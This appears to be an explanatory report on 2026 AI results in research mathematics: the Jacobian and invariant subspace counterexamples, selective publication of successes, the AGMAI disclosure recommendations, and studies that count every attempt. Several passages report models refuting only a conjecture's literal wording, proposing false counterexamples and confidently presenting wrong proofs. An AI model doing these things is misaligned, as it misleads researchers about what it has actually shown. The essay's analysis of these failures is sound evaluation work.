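A cubic usually has three solutions, so F usually sends three points to one. The third point sent to (−1/4, 0, 0) is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). This agrees with the geometric explanation Tao worked through in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). The map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and the resulting cubic usually has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial.

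Ordinary calculus is enough to show that the map is a counterexample, but people also checked it by computer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* and noted that Lean versions had appeared the same day. They also report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

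The map refutes the conjecture in every dimension from three up, because any extra coordinates can stay unchanged. In July, Tao described the two-dimensional case as still open.

### The invariant subspace problem

People can't check every counterexample by calculation. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. It is an infinite object, and most of the work is in proving that it is a counterexample.

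A linear operator moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or larger flat piece through zero that the operator maps into itself. For example, a rotation of three-dimensional space leaves its axis invariant. When coordinates are complex numbers, every operator on a finite-dimensional space leaves at least one line invariant.

In infinite dimensions there may be no such line. The points of the space ℓ² are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The shift operator puts a 0 at the front of each list and moves the other entries along one place. It leaves no line invariant, but it maps the subspace of lists that begin with 0 into itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator, one that never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and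 the whole space. "Closed" means the subspace contains the limits of its convergent sequences.

In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found bounded operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace in spaces more general than Hilbert spaces. Several mathematicians announced that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space such as ℓ² does have one. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo did so in January 2013 but withdrew their proof after a gap came to light within days, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Enflo also claimed a proof in *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023).

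Claude's five-page paper constructs an operator T on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. T is the limit of operators built from larger and larger finite blocks. Testing the blocks wouldn't help, because every operator on a finite-dimensional space of two or more dimensions has such a subspace. Checking T directly would mean showing, for every nonzero vector v, that linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on come arbitrarily close to every vector in ℓ². No finite calculation covers all those cases, so the paper assumes that T has an invariant subspace of this kind and derives a contradiction.

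People therefore have to check an argument, which is difficult. Anthropic's researchers read it, and the company published a Lean version along with a list of some differences between the two, such as a factor of two that appears only in the Lean version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three checkers accepted a fresh build of the code. It also reports that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general spaces that Enflo and Read had already dealt with.

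In another of the audit's checks, deleting the word "closed" from the formal statement made the proof fail. It should fail, because the altered statement is false. For any nonzero v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v, ... form an invariant subspace that is never all of ℓ². Every operator on ℓ² therefore has a nontrivial invariant subspace, though not necessarily a closed one. The problem is difficult only because the subspace must be closed.

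Claude's construction drew partly on one from an October result by OpenAI, which the model read on November 5 while working on the problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras. OpenAI had found an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces preserved by every operator that commutes with it. That was a more modest goal, since such an operator may still have ordinary invariant subspaces. OpenAI's construction kept its blocks separate, while Claude linked copies of the same block with small perturbations. Claude had its proof nine days after reading OpenAI's construction.

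### Refuting only the wording

The claim that at every party at least two guests know the same number of other guests is false for a party with one guest. This counterexample wouldn't impress anyone who made the claim, because they obviously meant parties with at least two guests, and for those the claim is true. Each of n guests knows between 0 and n − 1 others, but if one guest knows none of the others, no guest can know all of them. That leaves at most n − 1 different numbers for n guests, so two must match.

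Language models often refute the literal wording of a research conjecture rather than its intended meaning. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models conjectures sampled at random from recent papers and told them to interpret each one in the spirit its authors intended. One model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory. In another response, a model called a graph with a single vertex a "literal counterexample". Some responses included a paragraph headed "Scope", which explained that the conjecture was false exactly as stated and listed changes that would rescue it.

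The fault sometimes lies in how a conjecture is stated. Many conjectures depend on assumptions that appear only in a paper's introduction, or that specialists take for granted and never write down. Jenne and colleagues tried to have a model collect the relevant context for each conjecture, but even after they revised the instructions, a model reviewer often judged the context insufficient. An outsider who takes the statement literally may end up with a different problem from the one intended.

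An expert can check whether a refutation answers the intended question by first looking elsewhere in the paper for a condition missing from the conjecture's statement. If the authors assume throughout that their groups are nontrivial, the trivial group does not refute the conjecture they meant. The expert can then add the condition and look for further counterexamples. If one small repair removes the counterexample and leaves the difficult part of the conjecture unresolved, the model has found a mistake in the wording. If similar counterexamples keep appearing after each reasonable repair, the idea behind the conjecture is probably wrong. The authors can often settle the matter, and asking them is usually quickest.

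For each counterexample, Jenne and colleagues instead asked a new instance of the model that had produced it whether the conjecture's authors might have implicitly excluded the case. In one reply, the model wrote that the counterexample looked like "exploitation of a missing projectivity/properness hypothesis", meaning conditions that rule out certain geometric objects with missing points. Such replies help sort hundreds of results, but they are guesses about what the authors meant.

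The Jacobian counterexample passes these tests. The map is defined on three-dimensional complex space, which the conjecture explicitly covers, and no overlooked condition excludes it. The counterexample therefore refutes the conjecture as stated, though the two-dimensional case may still be true.

Refuting a conjecture's wording still has some value, because someone might otherwise rely on the false statement in a later proof. But it should count as a correction, and a company that lists such cases as refuted conjectures is claiming too much.

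### Testing proofs with counterexamples

A counterexample can show that a proof is wrong before anyone finds the faulty step. Claude's operator contradicts the conclusion of Enflo's 2023 paper, so that paper must contain an error. A reader can locate a mistake in any new claimed proof of the full Jacobian conjecture by applying each step to Alpöge's map and finding the first statement that fails for it.

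Readers can test the lemmas in an AI proof the same way, even if the main theorem may be true. Suppose a proof relies on the lemma that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. A short program that tries the values in order finds a counterexample at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41². Models are good at writing such programs. The mathematician Pixton (2025) found them much more useful for tasks like this, whose output is easy to check, than for judging whether a mathematical statement is true.

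If the program had stopped at n = 39, it would have found no counterexample. The value of a failed search depends on which cases it covered. If a search checks all 32,768 possible networks of acquaintances and strangers among six people and finds no counterexample, it proves that every group of six contains three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. When a claim covers infinitely many cases, a search can check only a small part of them. Aragon's program, for instance, confirmed the Erdős–Straus conjecture for all the difficult primes up to ten million.

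Random testing is good at catching lemmas that fail often. If a lemma is false in one case out of 1,000, 1,000 independent random tests have a 37 percent chance of missing the error, and 5,000 tests have less than a 1 percent chance. But many false statements fail only in very special cases or for enormous objects. For the Jacobian conjecture, computations had ruled out two-dimensional counterexamples up to degree 100, according to Monash Lens. The counterexample in three dimensions has degree 7. In the unit distance problem, the model's construction has a guaranteed advantage only with far more points than anyone could draw.

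A failure at n = 3 does not refute a lemma that concerns only sufficiently large n. If a lemma is false, the proof that relies on it has a gap, but the theorem may still be true and the lemma may be easy to replace. In Jenne and colleagues' experiment, a stronger model sometimes rejected claims from earlier attempts. One response stated that a "core perimeter inequality" in the previous attempt was false, although no expert confirmed this.

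Models also get counterexamples wrong. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher's observation from 2025 that "Some models claimed false counterexamples". Checking a proposed counterexample means confirming both that it meets the conjecture's conditions and that it lacks the property the conjecture predicts. The paper also mentions a genuine counterexample from late 2025, which researchers found with the help of a language model. It is a finite object that refutes a conjecture that majority vote is optimal in a certain problem with partly erased data. A direct calculation usually exposes a false counterexample if the object is finite, but an error in an infinite one can go unnoticed for as long as an error in any other proof.

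### Searching and understanding

In August 2026, Gowers observed that almost all of the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved with examples or counterexamples. He was referring to the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, OpenAI's construction of the first non-sofic group, a long-sought object in group theory, and its new lower bound for a problem about colouring networks. Skeptics can take this as evidence that the models mostly search. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* says that a counterexample requires only a single object "and permission to keep guessing until you have it".

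Gowers partly agrees. He expects models to do well at problems where someone who tries enough fairly ordinary ideas eventually gets lucky, because they know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. He notes that experts are often amazed by an AI solution at first, then decide that a suitable person could have found it easily with one small hint.

Brute-force guessing was very unlikely to find the Jacobian map. Tao pointed out that the Jacobian determinant of a degree-seven map in three variables can have about 1,300 non-constant coefficients, all of which have to vanish. A general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have 360 to adjust, far fewer than the number of equations. Something therefore had to direct the search towards maps with a special structure. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security,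 2026) suggests that the model combined an intuition acquired in training with extensive computation, which seems plausible.

How much Claude understood is less clear. The geometric explanation came after the map, so we can't tell from it whether Claude had the idea of factoring cubics or reached the formula by another route. We also can't tell from the map alone how many candidates Claude rejected.

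The invariant subspace result is better evidence of reasoning in this respect. A program can test millions of candidate maps for a constant determinant, but it can't test an operator on ℓ² against every possible subspace, so Claude needed an argument to know that its construction worked. The argument built on OpenAI's work, but much of what mathematicians do is adapt other people's constructions to harder problems.

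Search and reasoning also overlap more than the contrast suggests. Gowers points out that people who prove theorems constantly look for things that might exist, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work or an intermediate property that links two others. The difference may be how many bad options they consider. An experienced mathematician has what Gowers calls a "nose" for promising directions and ignores most of the others. GPT-5.6 Pro seemed to him to lack this. Its responses repeatedly described reducing his question to a narrower one, which sounded encouraging at first, but after five such reductions there was no obvious progress.

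Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns infinitely many zeros and so could not be proved by a single example. This makes it hard to argue that AI succeeds only at finding counterexamples, although Alpöge's months of guidance may have supplied some of the judgment that Gowers found missing.

Gowers wants to test whether models have such judgment. He suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models trained on less of the mathematical literature, because an idea that looks like deep thought in a leading model may come from a paper in its training data.

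## Selected results and the missing count of failures

A company that publishes only its model's successes can give a false impression of the model, even if every proof is correct, new and entirely the machine's work. Without knowing how often the model failed, readers have little idea how it would do on the next problem.

### Ten solutions and three possible models

If a company announces only that its model has solved ten open problems, readers can't tell whether the company had tried it on 20 problems, 200 or 4,000.

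A mathematician who gave the model ten new problems of the same kind would soon notice the difference:

| Problems tried | Success rate | Expected solutions to ten new problems | Chance of solving at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 4,000 | 0.25% | 0.025 | 2.5% |

Someone who has read only about the ten solutions will probably expect something like the first row.

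The company may also publish only some of the model's successes. If the model solved 60 problems and the company published the 10 most impressive, readers would underestimate how many problems the model can solve and overestimate how hard those problems usually are. Selective publication may not flatter a model in every respect, but it always prevents readers from working out the success rate.

### More attempts and easier problems

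A company can increase its number of solved problems without improving the model at all, by running it more often. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, ten attempts have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one solution, 100 have a 63 percent chance, and 500 have a 99 percent chance.

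This assumes the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Imagine two models that both solve 1 percent of problems on the first attempt. One has a 1 percent chance on every problem. The other always solves the same 1 percent of problems and never solves the rest. After 100 attempts at each problem, the first model has solved about 63 percent of them and the second still only 1 percent. Real models are probably somewhere in between, so we can't predict from a single-attempt score how much repeated attempts would help.

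Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small, older example of how combining runs raises a score. Epoch AI is the research organization behind FrontierMath, and Tier 4 is a set of 48 very hard problems. The best score in a single run had been 19 percent, but models had solved 13 of the problems, or 27 percent, between them. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in one run, including four that no model had solved before. Those four raised the combined total to 17, because GPT-5.2 Pro missed two problems that earlier models had solved. A company that counted every success by every version of its model would report the combined total, although no single run had achieved it.

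The choice of problems also changes p. Suppose a collection of 1,000 open problems contains 100 that a model solves 40 percent of the time and 900 that it solves 1 percent of the time. If the model attempts all 1,000, it will solve about 49, or 4.9 percent. If someone can pick out the 100 suitable problems in advance, the success rate rises to 40 percent. Choosing problems this way is sensible, and mathematicians do it too, but the 40 percent then applies only to problems like the ones chosen.

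OpenAI shifted its focus to Navier–Stokes partway through its work on all the open million-dollar problems. After its agents solved the unforced Euler problem, the company decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so it moved agents there from the other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and share them with the others.

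The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) across all the problems they attempted. About 130 billion of these went into Navier–Stokes, so more than half went into the other problems. Six of the prize problems were open at the time, and the system solved one. Calling this a one-in-six success rate would be unfair because OpenAI cut the other five attempts short. OpenAI described all of this in its announcement, so readers can at least take it into account.

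### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI disclosed less about its ten August results. Each was on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results include the non-sofic group that Gowers mentioned, new limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when certain groups can be told apart by an algebra built from them. For each solution, the company released a formal proof and the model's account of its thinking, but it did not publish a count of failures or the prompts, which Willison also wanted to see.

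Mathematicians had only rumours about how many problems had been tried. Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a report from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) said this meant a success rate of about 2 percent, which was much less impressive than solving a problem the first time anyone asked.

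The figure deserves little weight. Persiflage did not know how close the source was to OpenAI, and admitted that confirmation bias might make the number seem more plausible. Even if the rumour is accurate, 2 percent is only a minimum success rate, because OpenAI may have solved problems without publishing the results. A commenter on the blog had also heard that the company had plenty of unreleased results. If it had solved 60 of the 500 problems and published ten, the success rate would be 12 percent.

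The cost of the ten results is unclear too. OpenAI estimated that the "total number of tokens needed" for the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges for its model Sol. Willison took this as the cost of each solution, but a Forbes article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* took it as the cost of all ten, which fits the word "total" better.

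On either reading, the figure leaves out the cost of the problems that the model failed to solve. Suppose the ten solutions cost $200 each and OpenAI tried 500 problems at the same average cost. It would then have spent $100,000, or $10,000 for each published solution. If Willison is right, the total would be $1 million, or $100,000 for each published solution. That might still be a good price for solving a problem that experts have been stuck on for decades, but it is 50 times the price people would remember from the announcement.

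### About 4,000 problems in October

On September 21, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but the company had not yet published these results. When it released 722 papers on October 6, it also said it had tried about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. Outsiders could then estimate a success rate for one of the company's large collections of results for the first time.

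OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, one for each problem. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), these results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, so not all of them are solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. That gives three possible success rates:

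| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a solution in special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |

(Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 gives 18 percent, but this is not a success rate because many problems have several papers.)

These figures are approximate. The rate for all results would be 10.6 percent if "about 4,000" meant 3,500, and 8.3 percent if it meant 4,500. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew hardly change the rate. Undiscovered errors could change it more, because some results depend on others. For example, one paper concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in either would also leave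 a gap in this proof.

A 6 percent success rate on open research problems is impressive. No mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 problems from so many fields. The model also did more than look for counterexamples, which make up only 78 of the 372 results.

#### Why the September rate was so much higher

In September, OpenAI had published a chart of the same model's performance on open problems. Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) puts the model's highest pass rate on the chart at nearly 48 percent, almost three times GPT-6 Astra's best result. Leech and colleagues give the September rate as 45 percent and note that the October rate was much lower.

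The drop more likely reflects a difference in the problems, since the model is unlikely to have become five times worse in a month. Yicai describes the September problems as a curated set. Curators usually want clearly stated problems with answers they can check, and they leave out problems on which every model would score zero.

A single model can have both success rates. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 problems resembled the September set and the model solved 192 of those, or 48 percent. It would then reach a total of 372 by solving 180 of the other 3,600, or 5 percent.

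The two rates may also measure different things. The 48 percent is the highest point on a chart, so it presumably reflects the most favourable conditions OpenAI tested. The October figure counts only what OpenAI chose to publish, and it includes partial results, which the 48 percent may exclude. Without the two lists of problems and the rules for marking them, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. The two figures do not show that the model was getting worse or that OpenAI had exaggerated in September.

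Another way to avoid relying on a company's choice of problems is to use someone else's list. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models on the website Proof Atlas. That is 18 percent of the list, including any problems OpenAI never tried. It is twice the rate for the whole release, which is surprising if important problems are harder. OpenAI may have put more effort into the important problems, or the ranking may be biased towards problems that AI models can solve more easily.

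#### Prompts, computing power and reasoning

Dent reported that OpenAI said it obtained most of the October results from one prompt to one agent. This shows that people gave the model little guidance, but it does not show how many times the company ran each prompt. If it ran the same prompt 20 times and published only the best answer, that answer would still have come from one prompt to one agent.

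According to OpenAI, the most famous result in the October release, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computing power. The proof is therefore one of the least typical results in the release and a poor guide to the rest.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at between $100 and $1,000. As in August, these figures cover only successful attempts. If the company spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 results. The true figure may be higher, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may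 use up all its time when it doesn't.

OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten, which leaves 362 results with neither a summary nor a prompt. They also object to calling the compressed summaries "reasoning traces". Outsiders could not rerun any of the prompts because OpenAI had not released the model.

### What the advisory group recommended

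A week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton set out what AI companies should disclose about such results. Its members are nine mathematicians, including Gowers, Hairer, Vakil and Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they preferred to create an independent group. AGMAI takes no money from AI companies and has no power over their decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members have accepted no restrictions on what they say in public, except that they must not disclose confidential information.

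The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on September 29 as AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group recommends that a company explain how it came to use AI on each solved problem. A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and "how many other problems of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve".

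A count of failures can mislead unless the problems are of comparable difficulty. A company could raise its success rate by adding thousands of exercises, or end up with a rate that looks poor by trying every famous problem in mathematics. Two models that each solve 100 problems out of 1,000 are very different if one failed on 900 problems as hard as the Riemann hypothesis and the other on 900 that a good graduate student could solve.

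OpenAI said that it drew on the group's advice, and it followed some of the recommendations much more closely than others:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use | Declined |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Explain how the company chose the problems | No explanation in the announcement |
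| Publish the model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average for computing power |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean code for many results, some of it incomplete |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub, while looking into alternatives |
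| Fund work to understand the results, but let others direct it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the total, which was the most useful disclosure for judging the model. Subtracting 372 from 4,000 shows that the model produced no published result for about 3,600 problems. But the total does not indicate how hard those problems were, so it meets only part of the recommendation on failures.

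The company openly rejected the first recommendation, arguing that it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for those fields. This is a reasonable argument for testing, but it doesn't explain why the company could not publish all the prompts. Reporting all 4,000 problems with their outcomes would have taken very little work compared with solving 372 of them.

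### What a model can do and what it usually does

Some mathematicians objected to the whole release. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The association called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power", not of scholarship. It denied that the release advances mathematics, said that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

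Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared that sentence to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted his bizarre new identities. Ramanujan was a self-taught Indian mathematician whose letters astonished Hardy, a Cambridge mathematician, in 1913. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expected that people who understood their ideas could do many new things with them. He agreed with the association that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

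The association's complaint is mainly about how people should do mathematics and who should decide what gets done. The association names no false theorem and does not discuss the success rate. Its complaint could be right without the model being any less capable.

Ramanujan is also a good example for people who think the failures hardly matter. Nobody judges him by how many ideas he tried and abandoned. On this view, one brilliant proof shows that a system can produce brilliant proofs, even if it also failed 3,600 times.

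Several mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) reacted this way to individual proofs. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space called a manifold with a related object from another field, and Sauer found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. These observations would be just as striking if the model had failed at every other problem.

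They are right about what the model can do, because nobody produces a long proof by luck. If 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times, on average one of them will get ten heads without any skill. The quasi-Riemann proof, however, has 199 pages of connected argument. Luck may have helped the model find a promising approach, but it can't have filled in all the details. The claim that the model can prove major theorems therefore holds however many times it failed, as long as "can" means "sometimes does, with enough problems, attempts and computing power".

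People will take a claim that the model reasons at the level of a research mathematician as a prediction about the next problem. When a person proves a great theorem, that prediction is usually good, because we know from long experience that mathematicians who can do this can nearly always do a great deal of easier work in their field. We have much less experience of AI models. OpenAI also began training this model on August 28, less than six weeks before the October release, and a person couldn't try 4,000 problems in that time. A few successes are therefore weaker evidence of what the model usually does than they would be for a person.

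How much the success rate matters depends on what people want from the model. A mathematician with 100 open problems would be delighted to get six of them solved, if a proof checker could identify them. Someone who needs an answer to one particular question and can't check it would get very little from the same model.

For that second person, it also matters whether the model, when it fails, reports that it found no proof or confidently presents a wrong one. A count of solved and attempted problems doesn't distinguish these failures. A model that solves 6 percent of problems is safe to use without a checker if it reports that it found no proof for the rest, but if it confidently presents wrong proofs instead, 94 percent of its answers are wrong.

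To learn how often a model succeeds, people have to fix the list of problems before the model tries them, then report every result. *About FrontierMath* makes this case for Epoch AI's own collection of open problems, which Epoch chose with advice from mathematicians. It says the best AI results are impressive, but that it is hard to tell how common they are among problems people care about. A fixed collection provides the missing "denominator", the total number of problems to compare the successes with.

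OpenAI took such a test in the first round of First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten problems. The company published the attempts so that experts could find the mistakes in them.

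## Studies that report every attempt

In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that evidence about AI's ability to do research mathematics had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the remark and adds that nobody was systematically trying different models on the same problems.

Several teams have since come closer to controlled conditions by publishing the results for every problem on a fixed list. Their success rates range from under 1 percent to more than 50 percent, largely because the teams used different problems and defined success differently.

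### 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a model that reviews its answers, and this reviewer approved 212 of them. The team had too few experts to read 700 answers, so people read only those 212.

| Stage | Remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the agent | 700 | |
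| Answers the model reviewer approved | 212 | 488 |
| Answers people could mark as right or wrong | 200 | 12 |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 50 |
| Apparently new | 4 | 9 |

The agent therefore produced a correct, relevant and apparently new solution for 0.6 percent of the problems. This figure slightly overstates its success, because two of the four solutions answer only one part of a multi-part problem.

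The 488 answers that the reviewer did not approve may include some correct ones. More than two-thirds of the approved answers that people could grade were wrong, so the reviewer was too lenient with those.

The 50 answers that didn't address the intended question were harder to deal with. The team had not given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often picked another legitimate meaning of a technical term. Sometimes the problem was worded incorrectly. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly answered the question Erdős printed in a 1995 paper, but he had misstated the problem there, though he had stated it correctly elsewhere.

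The agent found five of the nine old solutions in the literature. It seems to have worked out the other four itself, but people later found earlier solutions to the same problems. The team originally counted five new solutions and eight old ones, but one of the five turned out to be old after the paper came out. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, still gives the original figures.

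Expert grading was also partly subjective. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, the best of the new results. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after arguing about it, so the paper uses a solution from another run.

Feng and colleagues emphasized all these figures on Tao's advice. They point out that people who say AI is accelerating science tend to cite cases where it was faster than a person. These cases don't include the hours people spend checking wrong answers, repairing subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

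A proof checker could have saved some of those hours. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Joseph Myers noted that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would be much less useful for deciding whether a correct answer had proved anything interesting. Barreto, who worked on the survey, had pushed for formal proofs, but the team decided that checking the formal statements would take too much effort.

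### Formal proofs for every success

Another DeepMind team did require formal proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports the results of running an agent on two lists of formal statements. The lists contained 353 statements from Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the prime numbers.

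The agent first uses a language model to outline a proof in Lean, with `sorry` marking the missing steps. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs, then tries to prove those steps. Another language model compares unfinished outlines, seven at a time, and the agent keeps revising the most promising ones until it has a complete proof or runs out of budget.

It resolved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5 percent, and 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures, or 8.9 percent. Lean verified each proof, so these totals include no wrong ones.

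The list of Erdős statements sometimes splits a problem into parts and includes variants of some problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems. Problem 12, for example, remains open because the agent settled only two of its three parts.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but they warn that this is not the full cost of discovery, because they had to run the agent on all 353 statements to find the ones it could resolve. At $300 per attempt, the run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine successes.

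They also tried a much simpler agent, in which a language model edits a Lean file and reads the error messages until the proof works. It resolved the same Erdős statements but cost more on the hardest ones. This was a surprise, since simple agents had performed poorly on competition problems when the project began. But the team compared the agents only on statements that the elaborate one had resolved, so the simple agent might have done worse, or better, on the rest.

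### Later models on fixed lists

A fixed list also lets people measure progress. In August 2026, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that language models with only a few basic tools had resolved 147 of the same 492 OEIS conjectures, or 30 percent, at no more than $50 per attempt. When the limit was $200, the best model resolved 44 percent of a random subset of 100.

The total had more than tripled in three months. DeepMind's 44 proofs were public by then, and the later models might conceivably have learned from them. But even if they had learned every one, at least 103 of the 147 would have been new, which is still more than twice DeepMind's total. (These are minor problems, however. Adamczewski describes their mathematical significance as uncertain and thinks most had received little attention.)

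Bloom used to criticize the use of Erdős problems as a benchmark, partly because they vary widely in difficulty. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and required a formal proof or disproof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 percent. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

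GPT-6 Astra also settled problem 1 on Bloom's site during that run. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of n positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model proved that no such fraction exists. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count the disproof in the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit, although a company choosing results for an announcement would probably have put it first.

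Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Including these, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five complete attempts each, and all 172 of those attempts failed. The results suggest that the model reliably solves a few of these problems, sometimes solves a few others and has little chance on most of the list at these budgets. If it instead had a 3 percent chance on every conjecture, the odds against solving problem 74 six times in a row would be more than a billion to one.

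Spending more produced more successes, but the average cost of each one rose. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per success. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures.

### 200 conjectures from recent papers

Most conjectures appear only in the research papers that propose them. Jenne and colleagues used language models to collect such conjectures from papers posted since February 2026, and kept 1,924 after filtering. They drew 200 papers at random and then one conjecture from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

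GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 problems, with access to the full papers and the web. Stronger models then tried the problems still unresolved, using the notes from earlier attempts. These models had no web access, because some of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had looked more like literature reviews than attempts to solve the problem.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Median cost |
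|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
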